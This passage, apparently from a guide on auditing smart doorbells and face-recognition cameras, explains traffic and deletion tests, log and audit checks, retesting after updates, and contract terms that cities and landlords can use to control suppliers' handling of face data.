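He should begin with a quiet hour, so he knows how much the doorbell sends when nobody is there. A friend then visits at set times, first with recognition switched on and then with it off. At the video rate used for the street cameras earlier, a 30-second visit could produce the following amounts of data:

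| What the doorbell might send | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds of video at 4 megabits per second | 15 megabytes |
| One uncompressed face crop | 38 kilobytes |
| One template | 2 kilobytes |

If 15 megabytes leave the house just after the bell rings, the doorbell has almost certainly sent video. If only a few kilobytes leave, it can't have sent a clip of that quality, but it could have sent a face template, which is small enough to pass for a routine status message. The test can therefore expose a false claim about video, but it is poor at exposing one about templates.

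Comparing visits with recognition on and off can narrow this gap. If the doorbell consistently sends 40 kilobytes more with recognition on, the feature is sending something, perhaps a face crop or the picture that accompanies an alert. If there is no difference, the result is unclear, especially when the doorbell uploads the whole clip either way and the supplier can recognise faces from it.

The number of visits also matters. If the doorbell uploads a picture on a share p of visits, and the visits are independent, the chance of seeing no upload in n visits is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of going unnoticed is

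p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten visits, this gives 26%, so a doorbell that sends a picture on a quarter of all visits, perhaps only when it fails to recognise someone, could still get through ten visits without an upload. Thirty visits reduce the figure to about 10%. Tom should include people the doorbell has never seen, and keep recording for several days in case it delays its uploads until night. A camera with its own mobile connection could upload pictures without going through the router.

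In *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices* (2019), Jingjing Ren, Daniel Dubois and colleagues used the same approach on a much larger scale. They tested 81 internet-connected devices, including cameras and video doorbells, in laboratories in the United States and Britain. In 34,586 controlled experiments, they switched the devices on, used them in known ways or left them idle, and recorded the traffic. Seventy-two of the devices contacted at least one destination that did not belong to the maker, such as a cloud host or another company. For 30 devices, the researchers could reliably infer from traffic patterns what the user or device was doing.

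The study covers many kinds of device besides cameras, and most of them are now old, so its percentages are a poor guide to a doorbell bought today. But its method still works. Tom's internet provider could also use it, and may be able to tell when someone is at the door.

### Delete a face and look for what remains

For this test, Tom enrols a willing friend, waits for the doorbell to name them on a few visits, and then deletes their profile. He should check the face library, the recorded clips and his partner's phone, because one of them may still show the name. The friend then visits again.

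If the doorbell still names the friend, the deletion has failed. If it treats them as a stranger, it may have deleted the template or only the name attached to it. If the app groups the new visit with clips from before the deletion, the system has either kept data that links them or computed a new template from the old video. Tom should repeat the test after deleting the clips too.

None of this reveals what remains on the supplier's servers, as the Guthrie case shows. In Europe the friend can ask the supplier for a copy of any personal data it holds about them, and a supplier that is responsible for the data normally has a month to answer. If it says it has none, the friend has a written statement that a regulator can check. But the supplier may say it cannot tell which data is theirs, or refer them to Tom.

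Deleting a template may also leave behind anything the supplier has already made from the picture, which is why the Ring settlement covered work derived from the videos. A buyer should ask whether the supplier trains its recognition software on customers' faces, because deleting one profile will not undo that training.

### Ask for the logs and the audit

Access logs are useful only if they cover the supplier's employees as well as the customer's own users. A city can test this by asking the supplier's support team to access a test camera at an agreed time, then checking the log. If the visit is missing, the log is incomplete. An entry shows only that the system records that method of access, and a database administrator may have another method that it doesn't record.

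Someone also has to read the logs. In December 2020, an intruder installed malware on Verkada's cloud servers, three months before the company's larger breach. According to Mondaq, the company did not notice for three weeks because its alerts were inadequate. Consultants then recommended better monitoring and logging, but the FTC alleges that the company did not act on this. The Record reports that an outside assessment in February 2021 found vulnerabilities that were still there when the hacker behind the larger breach got in weeks later.

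The city should therefore ask for the audit report and the dates on which the supplier fixed the faults. It also needs to know which software version the auditor tested, and whether the audit covered alerts, remote viewing and support tools. An audit limited to the recognition software would have missed the preview pictures that eufy uploaded.

A certificate is even weaker evidence. When eufy admitted uploading preview pictures, it said in the same statement that it complied with the GDPR and listed certifications to two international security and privacy standards and a European one for consumer devices. The certificates may have been valid, since such schemes mostly examine procedures or a fixed list of features, not every advertised promise. After the arrests in South Korea, Asia News Network's *How IP cameras become South Korea’s quiet privacy risk* (2025) reported similar doubts about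 that country's certification system.

### Test again after an update

An update can change where recognition happens without anyone touching the camera. Ring added Familiar Faces to doorbells that people already owned. Once an owner switched the feature on, a doorbell that had only filmed callers could begin sending their faces to the cloud for recognition. In *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*, Hall (2026) reported in June that Google would add recognition by clothing, which a test run in May could not have covered.

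Google is shutting down the app that its older Nest cameras use. Hawkins (2026) explains in *Google Is Shutting Down The Nest App* that existing devices can move to the Google Home app, but some saved data will not move automatically. Because these cameras keep their face libraries in the cloud, owners should ask whether Google deletes the old library after the move and by what date.

A landlord with 60 doors can install each update on one camera first, repeat the disconnection test and the known visits, and then update the rest. If the update is an urgent security fix, the landlord should install it at every door at once and run the tests afterwards.

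This routine can miss changes when recognition runs in the cloud. The supplier can put the pictures to a new use by changing the software on its own servers, which leaves the camera's version number and traffic the same. Even a local camera may contain a dormant feature that the supplier can switch on remotely. Repeating the tests every few months would catch some of these changes, but only an audit or a notice from the supplier would reveal a new use of data it already receives.

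### Terms for a city or landlord

A householder has to accept the supplier's standard terms or buy something else, whereas a city or large landlord can negotiate. The periods in the table are suggestions.

| Subject | Term to include | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The supplier gives 30 days' notice, or immediate notice of an urgent security fix, and states whether the update changes where face data is processed or stored, or who can read it | Compare the notice with the camera's version history and a new traffic test |
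| New features | Any new use of faces, bodies or clothing stays off until the operator agrees in writing, and refusing does not end security updates | Inspect the settings after each update |
| Police requests | The supplier discloses only what the law compels, tells the operator first unless the law forbids it, and reports every emergency disclosure | Ask for yearly totals, including zero |
| Deletion | The supplier deletes templates, face crops and match records within seven days of a request, and backups within 30 | Delete a test person and ask for written confirmation |
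| Staff access | The supplier opens customer data only with the operator's approval, and logs each occasion | Have support staff open a test camera |
| Audits | An independent tester examines the whole system every year, and the supplier fixes serious faults within 30 days | Read the report and the list of repairs |

The contract's clause on new features should list what the system may do, such as opening a door for an enrolled resident, and treat everything else as new. Otherwise, a supplier might describe a search for one person across all of a landlord's cameras as an improvement to an existing search tool.

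A contract can stop a supplier from volunteering data and require it to store so little that a court order yields almost nothing, but it can't prevent the supplier from obeying a valid order. The police clause should also cover requests that reach the operator directly, because a landlord with a searchable log can hand over a record of a tenant's movements without involving the supplier. A city that runs the cameras for its own police can't rely on a contract with itself, so it needs public rules on who may approve a search.

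The deletion clause should also apply when the contract ends. Otherwise the supplier could keep the templates of 300 residents after the landlord has lost any influence over the supplier. The landlord can make the last payment conditional on written confirmation that the supplier has deleted everything, including the copies in its backups.

Each contract term should specify a consequence for breaching it. A right to end the contract and recover the cost of replacing the cameras is more useful than a general promise to fix problems. Operators can't rely on a regulator to fine a company for security failures. The FTC's case against Verkada led to a $2.95 million penalty, but that was for unwanted marketing emails. For the security failures, the company had to adopt a security programme with outside audits.

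Residents are not usually parties to the contract, so they may be unable to enforce it. The landlord can repeat the main promises in each lease. Ana could then hold the landlord to them even if the landlord did not pursue the supplier. Couriers and visitors have no lease, so they depend on the landlord or a regulator to act for them.

Many landlords buy cameras from an installer who neither writes the software nor runs the servers. The eufy settlement is a useful model for them because it requires the distributors to check regularly that the developer tests its products for vulnerabilities and encrypts video in storage and in transit. A landlord can ask an installer to make the same checks, but should also have the maker sign the terms for updates, police requests and deletion, because the installer cannot carry them out.
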